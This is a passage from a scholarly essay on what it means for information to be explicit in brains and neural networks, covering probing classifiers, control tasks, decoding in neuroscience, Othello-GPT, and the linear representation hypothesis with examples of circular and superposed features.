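All three probes do equally well on the real tags. But the large network learns random tags almost as well, so its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo had sorted words by part of speech. The linear probe memorises less, although it still gets 71% of the random tags right. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

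Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy, that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. In their view, the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between the internal state R and the tag T. Every probe q gives a lower bound on it:

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R),

where H_q(T|R) is the probe's average surprise. The best probe gives the highest bound, so weaker probes only produce worse estimates. They also asked why a probe should lose credit for memorising, which is a large part of knowing a language.

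Their argument has an awkward consequence, which they drew themselves. BERT, another language model, almost certainly gives every word in every sentence a different pattern of activations. The activations therefore determine the sentence and carry exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would get the same score from BERT as from the raw text, so its score would depend on the language and not on BERT. (Unrestricted alignment maps, which translate a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, raise a similar problem.)

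Real probes miss some of the information in a representation. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT in eleven languages with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. They extracted more information about parts of speech from BERT in only five of the languages. In Turkish they extracted less, by about 4% of the total uncertainty about a word's part of speech. The true mutual information cannot be lower for BERT, because its activations determine the word, and the word determines its fastText numbers. The probes had too little training data to learn this mapping. So even the strongest available probe measures something closer to usable information than to mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field needed a rigorous definition of ease of extraction, and said that the definition by Xu and colleagues might be the only attempt so far.

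### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a graded measure that does not require choosing between weak and strong probes. Suppose Alice knows the internal states and the tags, Bob knows only the states, and Alice has to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain the probe on all the tags Bob has received and repeat the process until he has them all. The description length is the total number of bits sent, which is small if the probe learns from few examples and ends up accurate.

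On ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on random ones, a modest difference, but the real tags took 96 kilobits to send and the random ones took 515. Without compression, either set would take about 5,100 kilobits. On ELMo's input layer, which does not use context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still took fewer kilobits to send (173 against 302). Another version of the measure, which also counts the bits Alice needs to describe the probe's weights, ranks the tasks the same way.

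Description length, like Kirsh's measure, is a scale with no cut-off. But Kirsh's measure is how much computation a creature needs to extract information with the methods it has, while Voita and Titov measure how hard it is to find a method that works. A weighted sum with thousands of unrelated weights may take a great deal of data to learn, yet a neuron that already has the weights can compute it in one step. Kirsh's measure is the relevant one for an animal that has learned or inherited a readout. Description length matters more when a network has to learn a new task from its existing activity.

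One side of the debate used random labels as a baseline, and the other used random representations. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) showed that the two baselines are equivalent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a problem with control tasks, which use random labels. Its probe, which prompts the language model for an answer, got 74% of the random tags right. This made the probe look unselective, but other tests in the paper indicated that it was selective. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

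The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a proposal to report accuracy for probes ranging from simple to complex. This seems the best option, because readers who disagree about how simple a probe must be for information to count as "explicit" can each check the accuracy at their own limit.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes internal states from a model's written-out reasoning and trains probes to predict which ones will help when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26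 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

### An encoder and a decoder together

The debate about probes treats the decoder as the researcher's tool. In the Neural Engineering Framework, which the neuroscientists Chris Eliasmith and Charles Anderson developed for building models of the brain, it is part of what a representation is. According to a summary from the University of Waterloo, a population represents a quantity through a nonlinear encoding and a linear decoding together. Leaving out the timing of spikes, neuron i responds to a quantity x (which may be a list of numbers) with activity

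aᵢ = Gᵢ[αᵢ(eᵢ·x) + Jᵢ],

and the decoder estimates x as

x̂ = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + a_N φ_N.

The vector eᵢ is the neuron's preferred direction, αᵢ sets its sensitivity, Jᵢ sets its background input, and Gᵢ is its nonlinear response. The φᵢ are the decoding weights.

A nonlinear encoding does not rule out a linear decoding. Suppose x is the pair (a, b) and four neurons respond with

- n₁ = max(0, a + b)
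- n₂ = max(0, −a − b)
- n₃ = max(0, a − b)
- n₄ = max(0, −a + b).

Each neuron is active for exactly one of the four patterns. Weighted sums recover a as (n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄)/2 and b as (n₁ − n₂ − n₃ + n₄)/2. Different weights give the product, ab = (n₁ + n₂ − n₃ − n₄)/2, so a, b and ab are equally explicit on the linear test. In the framework, the weights for a and b define what the population represents, and the weights for ab compute a function of it. The activity alone does not determine which weights have which role, so a theorist has to look at how the rest of the system uses the neurons.

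The strength of a connection between two neurons combines the sending neuron's decoding weights with the receiving neuron's preferred direction. The decoders are therefore not separate parts of the brain, and nobody can read them directly from the connection strengths.

The framework assumes that linear decoding is good enough. In support of this, according to the Waterloo summary, nonlinear decoding generally adds less than 5% more information. That figure applies to recovering the signal that the neurons encode, but not to computing every function of that signal. Target matches in IT are an exception because they depend on two signals at once. A defender of the framework could answer that the brain computes matches with another layer of neurons, each of which still decodes linearly.

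### Should anyone set the limit in advance?

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Stephan Pohl and colleagues are sceptical of limits that researchers set on the complexity of the neural code before looking at the evidence. They distinguish two uses of a decoder, one of which is as a statistical tool for estimating how much information the activity carries. For this use, a more flexible decoder is better, provided it does not overfit, because any decoder gives only a lower bound on that information. Comparisons are risky for the same reason. A linear decoder can recover colour better than shape even if the activity carries more information about shape, in a form that the decoder misses.

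When a decoder is also meant to model how the brain reads neural activity, researchers usually insist that it be linear. Pohl and colleagues agree that linear codes are useful, and they expect that evolution may have favoured them for some important features. But the brain is a deep network that can approximate codes of any complexity, so they see no reason to assume that it always uses simple ones. They would rather find the right decoder by experiment. If a person sees a line tilted 30 degrees and reports 25, a decoder that also gives 25 degrees from that trial's activity, and matches the person's errors on other trials, is a good candidate for the one the brain uses. A decoder that is more accurate than the person would be a worse candidate, because it would not reproduce those errors.

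The best defense of limiting the decoder is that the limit can help identify the format of information, whatever the brain itself can read. Kriegeskorte and Douglas consider the limits of linear decoders useful, because a decoder that works with only one format reveals the format of whatever it finds. On this view, information is "explicit" if reading it takes no more than one simple step, though the brain may well also use information that takes several. A deep network's power doesn't make it a better test of explicitness, because that power comes from many stages of processing, which the term is meant to exclude. Without some limit on the decoder, object identity would count as explicit even in the retina.

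This reply justifies setting some limit, but it does not show that the limit should be a weighted sum. Baker and colleagues note that a weighted sum can be too strict a limit for neurons that compute nonlinear functions and too loose for neurons with few connections. A conventional limit is enough for comparing two brain areas, as long as it is the same for both. But a claim that information is ready for a particular consumer requires evidence about which inputs that consumer receives and what it can compute from them.

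## Do the definitions pick out the same property?

If the five definitions described one property, they would classify the same information as explicit. The table below applies them to six cases. Two concern parity (whether a number is odd or even). The others are object identity in the retina, the ages superposed in the pet network's two connections, a variable that a researcher can decode but nothing in the brain reads, and a rule that a person follows but cannot state.

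| Case | Marr | Distinct symbol | Low access cost | Reportable knowledge | Linear decodability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, in binary | Explicit: the last digit shows it | Explicit: the last digit is its symbol | Explicit: one digit to read | Depends on the reader | Explicit: one unit carries it |
| Parity, in base 3 | Implicit: the reader must combine digits | Implicit: no digit stands for it | Less explicit the longer the numeral | Depends on the reader | Implicit: no weighted sum gives it |
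| Object identity in the retina | Implicit: the activity describes light | Implicit: no token for the object | Implicit: many stages of work remain | Explicit for the viewer, thanks to later stages | Implicit: no flat cut separates objects |
| Ages in the connections | Implicit: no process reads the strengths | Implicit: the ages share both connections | Explicit for Clark: a few operations | Varies between cases in people | Undefined: the strengths stay the same on every trial |
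| Decodable but unread variable | Explicit if the notation has an entry for it | Implicit for Dennett, who requires a reader | Cheap for the researcher, out of reach for the brain | Implicit | Explicit |
| Rule followed but not stated | Implicit if built into a process | Depends on whether a symbol encodes it | Depends on which process needs it | Implicit | Undefined: the rule stays the same on every trial |

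In binary, the last digit is the remainder after dividing by 2, so it is a symbol for parity as well as an easy clue to it. In base 3, each digit multiplies a power of 3, and every power of 3 is odd. A 1 therefore adds an odd number to the total and a 2 adds an even number, so a number is odd if its numeral contains an odd number of 1s. For example, 37 is 1101, which has three 1s, and 1024 is 1101221, which has four. Changing any 0 to a 1 reverses the answer, so a reader cannot skip a digit. If each digit is the activity of one unit, a weighted sum cannot separate odd numbers from even ones. It fails for one-digit numerals, because 1 is odd and lies between 0 and 2, which are even.

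Four of the definitions agree about parity and the retina, which may be why people treat them as one idea. Reportability is the exception because it depends on the person rather than on the notation or the retina. Someone who has just counted the 1s in a base-3 numeral can state its parity, but someone who has never learned binary cannot read parity off a binary numeral.

The definitions differ more deeply over the connections of the pet network. Steiner points out that the symbol-based and access-based views classify knowledge stored this way in opposite ways. He also finds Dienes and Perner's definition unclear here, because connection strengths could have the function of indicating a content too. Knowledge stored in the same way can also differ in whether a person can report it. When a woman is not thinking about Paris, her synapses presumably store both her knowledge that it is the capital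 of France and whatever lets her judge strings from an artificial grammar, but she can state only the first.

The linear test is misleading when applied to the network's inputs. The network multiplies its first input by 13 and its second by 2 and adds the results, so it is a linear decoder. A researcher who fitted a decoder to the two input patterns could find the same weights and conclude that the input units make the pets' ages explicit. But the inputs only indicate which pet the question is about, and the ages are in the decoder's weights.

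Drayson, in *The psychology of implicit knowledge*, cites a speaker's knowledge of her language as the standard example of following rules that one cannot state. A language module might contain symbols for the rules of grammar, or it might simply work in accordance with them.

### Content, consumer and cost

The best case for unity is that each definition describes the same relation but leaves part of it unstated. Let R be a state, X the content in question, C the consumer, and k the highest cost at which information still counts as ready for use. Then X is explicit in R, for C, if

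cost_C(R → X) ≤ k,

where the left-hand side is the least computation with which C can get X from R. On this view the definitions disagree because their authors had different consumers and limits in mind.

| Definition | Content | Consumer | Permitted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marr | Whatever a notation describes | A later process | Low, with no fixed limit |
| Low access cost | Any information | A named creature or system | A matter of degree |
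| Linear decodability | A variable | One idealised neuron | One weighted sum and a threshold |
| Reportable knowledge | A fact, and often that one knows it | The processes that produce speech | None stated |
| Distinct symbol | What the symbol stands for | None, or any mechanism that reads it | None stated |

The scheme removes some apparent conflicts. A variable can be explicit for a researcher with electrodes but inaccessible to the animal, because the researcher and the animal are different consumers. Usable information also fits the scheme, with a family of decoders as the consumer, although it measures how well the decoders can predict, not how much computation they use.

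Linear decodability is a special case of Kirsh's measure in which the consumer is a neuron that receives the activity of every unit in a population and can only compute a weighted sum and compare it with a threshold. If that operation counts as one step, a category takes one step to read when some weights and some threshold give the right answer, which is the condition for linear decodability. Ritchie and colleagues make the same connection, citing Kirsh for the idea that information is explicit or implicit relative to a procedure for reading it.

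What counts as a step also depends on the consumer. A serial computer needs a thousand multiplications and about as many additions to do what the neuron does with a thousand inputs.

We can extend the measure to information that fails the linear test. With only the units for a and b, computing the product ab takes two steps, one for r₃ and one for the final sum. But two steps are enough to compute anything if the number of neurons is unlimited. For example, two steps can determine whether a 20-digit base-3 numeral is odd or even. Each digit has a unit that is active only when the digit is 1. In the first step, the first of 20 neurons fires if at least one unit is active, the second if at least two are, and so on. In the second step, a last neuron adds up their outputs with weights that alternate between +1 and −1. The result is 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even.

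More generally, the first layer could contain a neuron for every possible pattern of activity, and the last neuron could then map each pattern to the right answer. For 300 units that are either on or off, this would take 2³⁰⁰ neurons, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If we counted only steps, even object identity in the retina would be two steps away. So anyone who extends the linear test beyond one step has to count neurons and connections too, as Kirsh's remark about trading connections for time suggests.

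### What the idealised neuron gets for free

The one step does not include learning the weights or finding the right units, both of which a real neuron has to do. A researcher chooses which recordings to give the decoder, and the fitting procedure assigns low weights to units that don't help, but a neuron has to form synapses with the useful units among many others.

To use information, a neuron also needs a connection to the cells that carry it. Baker and colleagues treat availability as a separate aspect of usability, since a state in one brain area is not usable in another if it cannot influence that area, or cannot do so fast enough. A neuron with few connections may be able to use one code better than another, even if a linear decoder reads both equally well.

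Suppose that 1,000 neurons each carry an equally faint signal about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, with independent noise, and that a linear decoder reading all of them is right 95% of the time. The separation between the two categories (d′) grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so a neuron connected to only 100 of them would be right about 70% of the time. If one neuron carried the whole signal instead, the linear test would give the same score, but a downstream neuron would need only a single synapse to reach 95%.

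Linear decodability therefore measures how easily a neuron with ideal connections could extract the information. Extraction can be harder for a real neuron that computes weighted sums, and it is impossible if the neuron has no connection to the cells that carry the information.

### Symbols and reports

The distinct-symbol view does not fit the scheme, even if the permitted computation is set to zero, because a symbol for X can still take computation to interpret. Kirsh's sentence about the police, for example, has a word for every part of its meaning but is still hard to understand.

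Information can also be easy to get without a symbol that represents it. Dienes and Perner give the example "The present king of France is bald", which conveys that France has a king. A listener grasps this immediately, but the speaker can fairly claim not to have said it, because the sentence does not express it. In ordinary speech, then, whether something is explicit depends on what the words mean, not on how easily the listener understands it.

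The symbol-based and linear definitions conflict even about codes that neuroscientists regard as good. In the example of Joe and Sam, the same two units carry both the face and its pose, and a different weighted sum recovers each, so both variables pass the linear test. But Steiner holds that a set of units cannot explicitly carry two contents at once, so neither would be explicit on his definition. He could reply that there are two vehicles if the units project to two readout neurons, because he allows researchers to tell overlapping vehicles apart by their timing and by what they connect to. That reply identifies the vehicle partly by its consumers, although Steiner wanted explicitness to be a property of the vehicle itself.

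A defender of the scheme could say that symbols matter only because they make information easy to read, revise and combine. This is plausible, but it makes symbols one cause of explicitness rather than what explicitness is. Fodor could not accept that, because he introduced explicit symbols to explain how a thought can cause behaviour in virtue of its content, and ease of access does not explain this.

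Reportable knowledge seems easier to fit, since the processes that produce speech are an obvious consumer. But reportability also changes what has to be represented. For Dienes and Perner, a person with fully explicit knowledge represents that she knows this is a cat, as well as that it is a cat. A system could get from an image to "cat" in one step without representing that it knows this, and making "cat" easier to read would not add that representation. Reportability also doesn't limit how much processing retrieval can take. Someone who needs a minute to recall a former neighbour's name still knows it explicitly.

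The scheme therefore unites Kirsh's measure, linear decodability and the part of Marr's account about how easily information can be used. Having a distinct symbol and being reportable are different properties, although information with either one is often easy to use as well.

### Does the word need one meaning?

A scientific word can be useful without picking out one property. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, argues this for "representation". In Richmond's view, the word lets researchers use the structure of one domain as a model of another. For example, an engineer who thinks of voltages as 1s and 0s can, without defining representation, describe a circuit in terms of logic and see which parts of the circuit must correspond to which parts of the model. Philosophers usually assume instead that explanations in terms of representation work by attributing a special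 property to parts of the brain, and so they try to define that property.

In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the ambiguity of "representation" for another reason. They argue that nobody can make "neural representation" precise yet, because nobody knows what form a successful explanation of perception or memory will take. People see flashes of light when they press on their eyes, which indicates that retinal neurons respond to pressure as well as light. Scientists connect only the response to light with vision, so they still say that these neurons represent light.

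The meaning of "representation" seems unsettled. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers, who rated different ways of describing the brain's response to things such as faces. The respondents were unsure which kinds of brain activity involve representations, and they preferred causal descriptions such as "responding". Their answers differed little between disciplines.

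The same ambiguity in "explicit" is harder to excuse. Even without a complete theory of vision, researchers can tell whether a claim concerns a symbol, a weighted sum or a verbal report, so they can say which they mean.

### The decoder's dictum

The decoder's dictum, which Ritchie and colleagues reject, is that successfully decoding information from a pattern of activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. The dictum extends the argument for the linear test. If a linear decoder works roughly as the brain's own readout does, then the information it finds is probably in a format the brain can use, and the activity probably represents that information.

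Ritchie and colleagues reply that a decoder and a brain may rely on different features of the same activity. In their first example, researchers decode the orientation of stripes from scans of V1. Neurons in V1 that prefer similar orientations are grouped in columns, but a typical voxel is too large to resolve them. The decoder may instead rely on chance differences in how the voxels sample the columns, a large-scale bias in V1's map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the striped patch. So even in V1, which is known to represent orientation, a successful decoder may not be using the same signal as the brain.

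Motion is a more striking case. Most cells in area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of V1 cells are sensitive to motion. Yet Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from brain scans with 86% accuracy in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. Other researchers later found a bias in the responses of V1 and its neighbouring areas, but not MT+, that seems to explain the difference. High decoding accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which area specialises in a variable.

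Researchers can also fail to decode information that neurons represent. Dubois and colleagues compared scans of face-selective areas in macaques with recordings from single neurons. In the most forward of these areas, they could not decode a face's identity from the scans, even though the neurons represented identity strongly.

Decoding accuracy may also be unrelated to behaviour. Williams and colleagues scanned people judging shapes, and could decode the shape's category from both early visual areas and a later area, the lateral occipital complex. Decoding from the later area worked only on trials where the person answered correctly. Decoding accuracy in the early areas did not depend on whether the answer was correct, which suggests that the judgement did not draw directly on the patterns there.

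These results are strong evidence against applying the dictum to brain scans. They are weaker evidence against applying it to recordings of individual neurons, because in the motion and face examples, knowledge of individual neurons showed that the scans were misleading.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest using a psychological model to connect the structure of the brain activity to behaviour. In two studies, Carlson, Ritchie and others found that people categorised a picture faster when its activity pattern lay further from the decoder's boundary. One would expect this if the brain's decision used a similar boundary. This finding is better evidence than the decoder's accuracy alone, though a clearer picture could produce both a more distinctive pattern and a faster answer without one causing the other.

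Researchers can also test whether activity affects later processing. Sorensen, Avcu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex*, argue that activity is a functional representation only if it does. They recorded magnetic and electrical brain signals from 20 people listening to words and nonwords. They trained decoders to distinguish items that sound like "pig", such as "pick" and "pid", from items that sound like "toad", then tested the decoders on "pig" and "toad" themselves. To test for influence, they used Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. Baker and colleagues warn that inferences from time delays can be unreliable in a system as complex as the brain, so experiments that change the activity directly are still the better test.

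### Must explicit information be used?

Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels of research on representation, based on whether information is present, usable or used. Level 1 requires only that the information is present. Level 2 requires it to be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. Level 3 requires the system to use it.

Linear decodability, Kirsh's measure, and Marr's idea of ease belong to Level 2. Fodor's slogan belongs to Level 3 because it concerns thoughts that cause something. A person's report also provides evidence at Level 3, since the reported information must have influenced her speech.

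Each level allows researchers to ask different questions, so the levels are not a ranking. At Level 1, a representation cannot be wrong. If activity in the fusiform face area rises for faces and also for electrical sockets that look like faces, it correctly represents "face or face-like socket". At Level 2, a researcher can say that the area's task is to find people, so its response to the socket is a misrepresentation. At Level 3, good information can also be misused. For example, someone who has just put on glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side of a cup, although her visual system still has good information about where the cup is.

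Evidence that the brain uses information does not establish the information's format or content. Scientists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and controls how the frog catches prey. They still do not know the format of the information, and they disagree about whether the activity means "food" or "small moving object". A researcher who wants to know whether information is explicit therefore has to study its format separately.

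That is one reason to study usability in its own right. Another is that an increase in usable information helps explain why the brain processes signals at all. Claims about usability are also testable, because a researcher can specify a kind of decoder and check whether it succeeds. Success shows how the brain could perform a task, but not that it does so this way.

Information can also be usable well before anyone uses it. Baker and colleagues describe a person who has memorised the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing what it means. The memory barely affects her behaviour at first, but it helps her once she starts learning the language. A definition that required current use would exclude the memory just when a psychologist would want to explain how it contributes to learning.

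At least on the definitions based on access, information can be explicit without being in use. But calling it "usable" can overstate how available it is. If no connection leads from one area to another, the second could use the information in the first only if a new connection were added. Baker and colleagues accept that availability brings Level 2 close to Level 3.

Engineers who build brain–computer interfaces need signals that a decoder can read, whether or not the brain already uses them. If nothing in the brain uses a signal, the engineers can supply the missing consumer by connecting the decoder to a cursor or a robotic arm. Present use may still matter, because research on macaques suggests that the activity patterns that work well for controlling such a device are largely ones that the animal's brain already produces.

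## How explicit are the variables inside artificial neural networks?

Machine learning researchers use much the same linear test as neuroscientists. In 2017 Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio fitted linear classifiers, which they called probes, to the activations in each layer of a network to see how much task-relevant information a weighted sum could recover from that layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an influential early use of probes as a diagnostic tool.

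Word vectors had already suggested that networks might organise concepts along straight lines. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that a language model's vectors for words obey rough equations such as

king − queen ≈ man − woman,

as if one direction in the space stood for gender. The pattern was less general than it looked. GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

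*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularised the general claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. This claim is now called the linear representation hypothesis, a phrase that Lee and colleagues found in two new papers from 2022 and 447 from 2025.

### Reading, changing and building

Researchers mean at least three things by the hypothesis. The reading version is the linear test, applied to a network's activations. On the changing version, adding a fixed vector to the activations changes the variable, and the network's output changes to match. On the building version, the activations are a sum of directions, one for each feature present in the input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes this as

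f(x) = A z(x),

where f(x) is the list of activations for input x, each column of the matrix A is one feature's direction, and z(x) lists how strongly each feature is present. No entry in z(x) is negative, and at most K of them are above zero.

A good direction for reading a variable can be a poor one for changing it. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the best decoder gives unit 2 a negative weight to cancel noise, so adding the decoder's weights to the activations would also lower unit 2. Seeing a cat rather than a dog does not lower unit 2 on average, because its average response is the same for both animals.

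Lee and colleagues also distinguish claims about how a representation forms from claims about whether the network uses it. In 2024 Park and colleagues showed that reading a variable with a linear probe and changing it by adding a vector can be unified mathematically, but their proof covers only a language model's last layer. Experiments usually find that both methods work best in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

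The hypothesis also varies in scope. The strong form is that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak form is that they represent some of them this way. A single counterexample would refute the strong form, but none can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose that each claim specify a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs, so that an experiment could refute it.

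### Black and white, or mine and yours?

The choice of feature settled a dispute about the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's vocabulary is the 60 squares on which a player can place a disc, and nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games does not explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began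 with one particular opening move, out of the four possible.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but probes with a hidden layer did well. Both kinds were wrong at least a quarter of the time on an untrained network, so the good results did not come just from the hidden layer computing the board itself.

| Probe | What it reports | Lowest error in any layer |
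|---|---|---|
| Linear (Li and colleagues) | Black, white or empty | 20.4% |
| With a hidden layer (Li and colleagues) | Black, white or empty | 1.7% |
| Linear (Nanda and colleagues) | Mine, yours or empty | 0.4% |

To test whether Othello-GPT uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output changed to a different disc on one square. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. They concluded that the network uses a representation of the board, and that this representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

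Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, also used a linear probe, but with different labels. Their probe classified discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), with an error rate of 0.4%.

The two descriptions are related by a product. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then mt, where +1 means black and −1 means white. Like the product ab, it can't be computed as a weighted sum of its two factors. This also explains the linear probe's high error rate. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 25% of the time. Nanda and colleagues report the same error rate for a linear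 probe of colour.

Editing the network's representation of a disc's owner also changes its output as expected. Nanda and colleagues switched the owner by adding a vector to the activations in several layers, and the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the step-by-step method. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

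But the network does not always depend on the whole board. Late in the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the one where probes can first recover every square. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler calculations may be enough when few squares are empty. Changing the board still changed the predictions in these positions, so the network probably uses more than one method.

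Later work supports the finding that models trained on Othello represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and found that they learned similar features of the board.

### Can a new description make anything explicit?

In Othello-GPT, ownership is explicit by the linear test and colour is implicit, although anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. Similarly, Marr's numerals can be converted from one system to another, but each system makes different information explicit. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law, linearly, but represents distance itself nonlinearly.

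This flexibility could make the hypothesis empty. If a linear probe for one variable fails, a researcher can look for another variable that a weighted sum does recover and call that the real feature. Such a variable always exists, because any weighted sum of the activations is itself a variable that a linear probe can recover.

Labelling the discs "mine" and "yours" is better than an arbitrary relabelling for two reasons. The rules of Othello treat the players alike, so, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, finding the legal moves requires only knowing which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. The new labels also led to an experiment in which adding the vectors changed the predicted moves as expected. Without such support, success after a change of labels is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

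### Days of the week in a circle

Some features are hard to describe as a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time. They grouped similar directions and found that both models represent the days of the week, and the months of the year, in order around a circle. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that these models use them to do arithmetic with days and months.

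Days of the week represented as points on a circle can pass the reading test. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is about 51.4° further around the circle, a decoder can detect Thursday by using Thursday's own coordinates as its weights. The weighted sum is 1 for Thursday, about 0.62 for Wednesday and Friday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Thursday.

But adding a single vector can't move every day forward by one. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is outside the circle and about 18° back towards Wednesday. To move every day forward by one, a network has to rotate the circle. Rotation is still a linear operation, because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the two old ones.

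Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude can be split if they vary independently, but a circle can't, because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. The circles therefore refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but not the broader version that Engels and colleagues propose, in which activations are sums of features that may each occupy a few dimensions. They describe their circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace.

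More recent work casts doubt on whether the points between the days represent times of day. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases for early or late times moved a weekday slightly towards the previous or next day, as though the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences combining 22 clock times with each of the seven days. The clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts.

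Moving the activations part of the way to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Moving them in a direction outside the plane of the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one or two hours. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activations steadily round the circle in an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. In ordinary text, the activations also clustered around the seven days. The circle therefore seems to make the day explicit but not the time of day, which the model represents mostly along another direction. The seven days still share a plane, so they remain a counterexample to the claim that every feature has one direction.

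### Onion codes

Small recurrent networks provide a more serious counterexample. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a single state from each step to the next. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that such networks can encode an item's position by magnitude instead of direction, in concentric layers like an onion's.

A single unit that encodes two variables is enough to show the problem. Suppose a and b are each +1 or −1, and the unit's activity is a + b/10.

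| Activity | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.9 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +1 | −1 |
| 1.1 | +1 | +1 |

The variable a can be read with a threshold at zero. No single threshold works for b, because its two values alternate along the line, so a reader has to find a and subtract it first. Yet adding 0.2 always changes b from −1 to +1, whatever the value of a. In this example, b passes the test of changing even though it fails the test of reading.

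Lee and colleagues count the onion code, like the circles, as a counterexample to the strong form of the hypothesis. It shows that a network can learn a code that a weighted sum cannot decode. It is not evidence that large language models use such codes, since those models have a different architecture and learn from different data.

### More features than units

The building version allows a network to represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. If each feature had its own unit, or its own perpendicular direction, a layer with two units could hold only two features. But suppose three features have directions 120° apart in a plane:

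v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each feature is either present or absent, and the activity of the two units is the sum of the directions of the features that are present. To detect feature 1, a decoder can use that feature's direction, v₁, as its weights.

| Features present | Weighted sum for feature 1 |
|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 |
| Only 2, or only 3 | −0.5 |
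| 2 and 3 | −1 |
| All three | 0 |

As long as the three features never occur together, a threshold of 0.25 always gives the right answer, and the same method works for the other two features. If all three are present, their directions cancel out and the activity is the same as when none is present, so no decoder of any kind can tell the two cases apart.

Superposition thus makes explicitness depend on how many features are active at once. If only one of the three features can be present at a time, the weighted sums for "present" and "absent" differ by at least 1. If two can be present, the sums may differ by only 0.5, so the same amount of noise causes more errors. A feature can therefore pass the linear test when few features are active and fail it when more are, although its direction has not changed.

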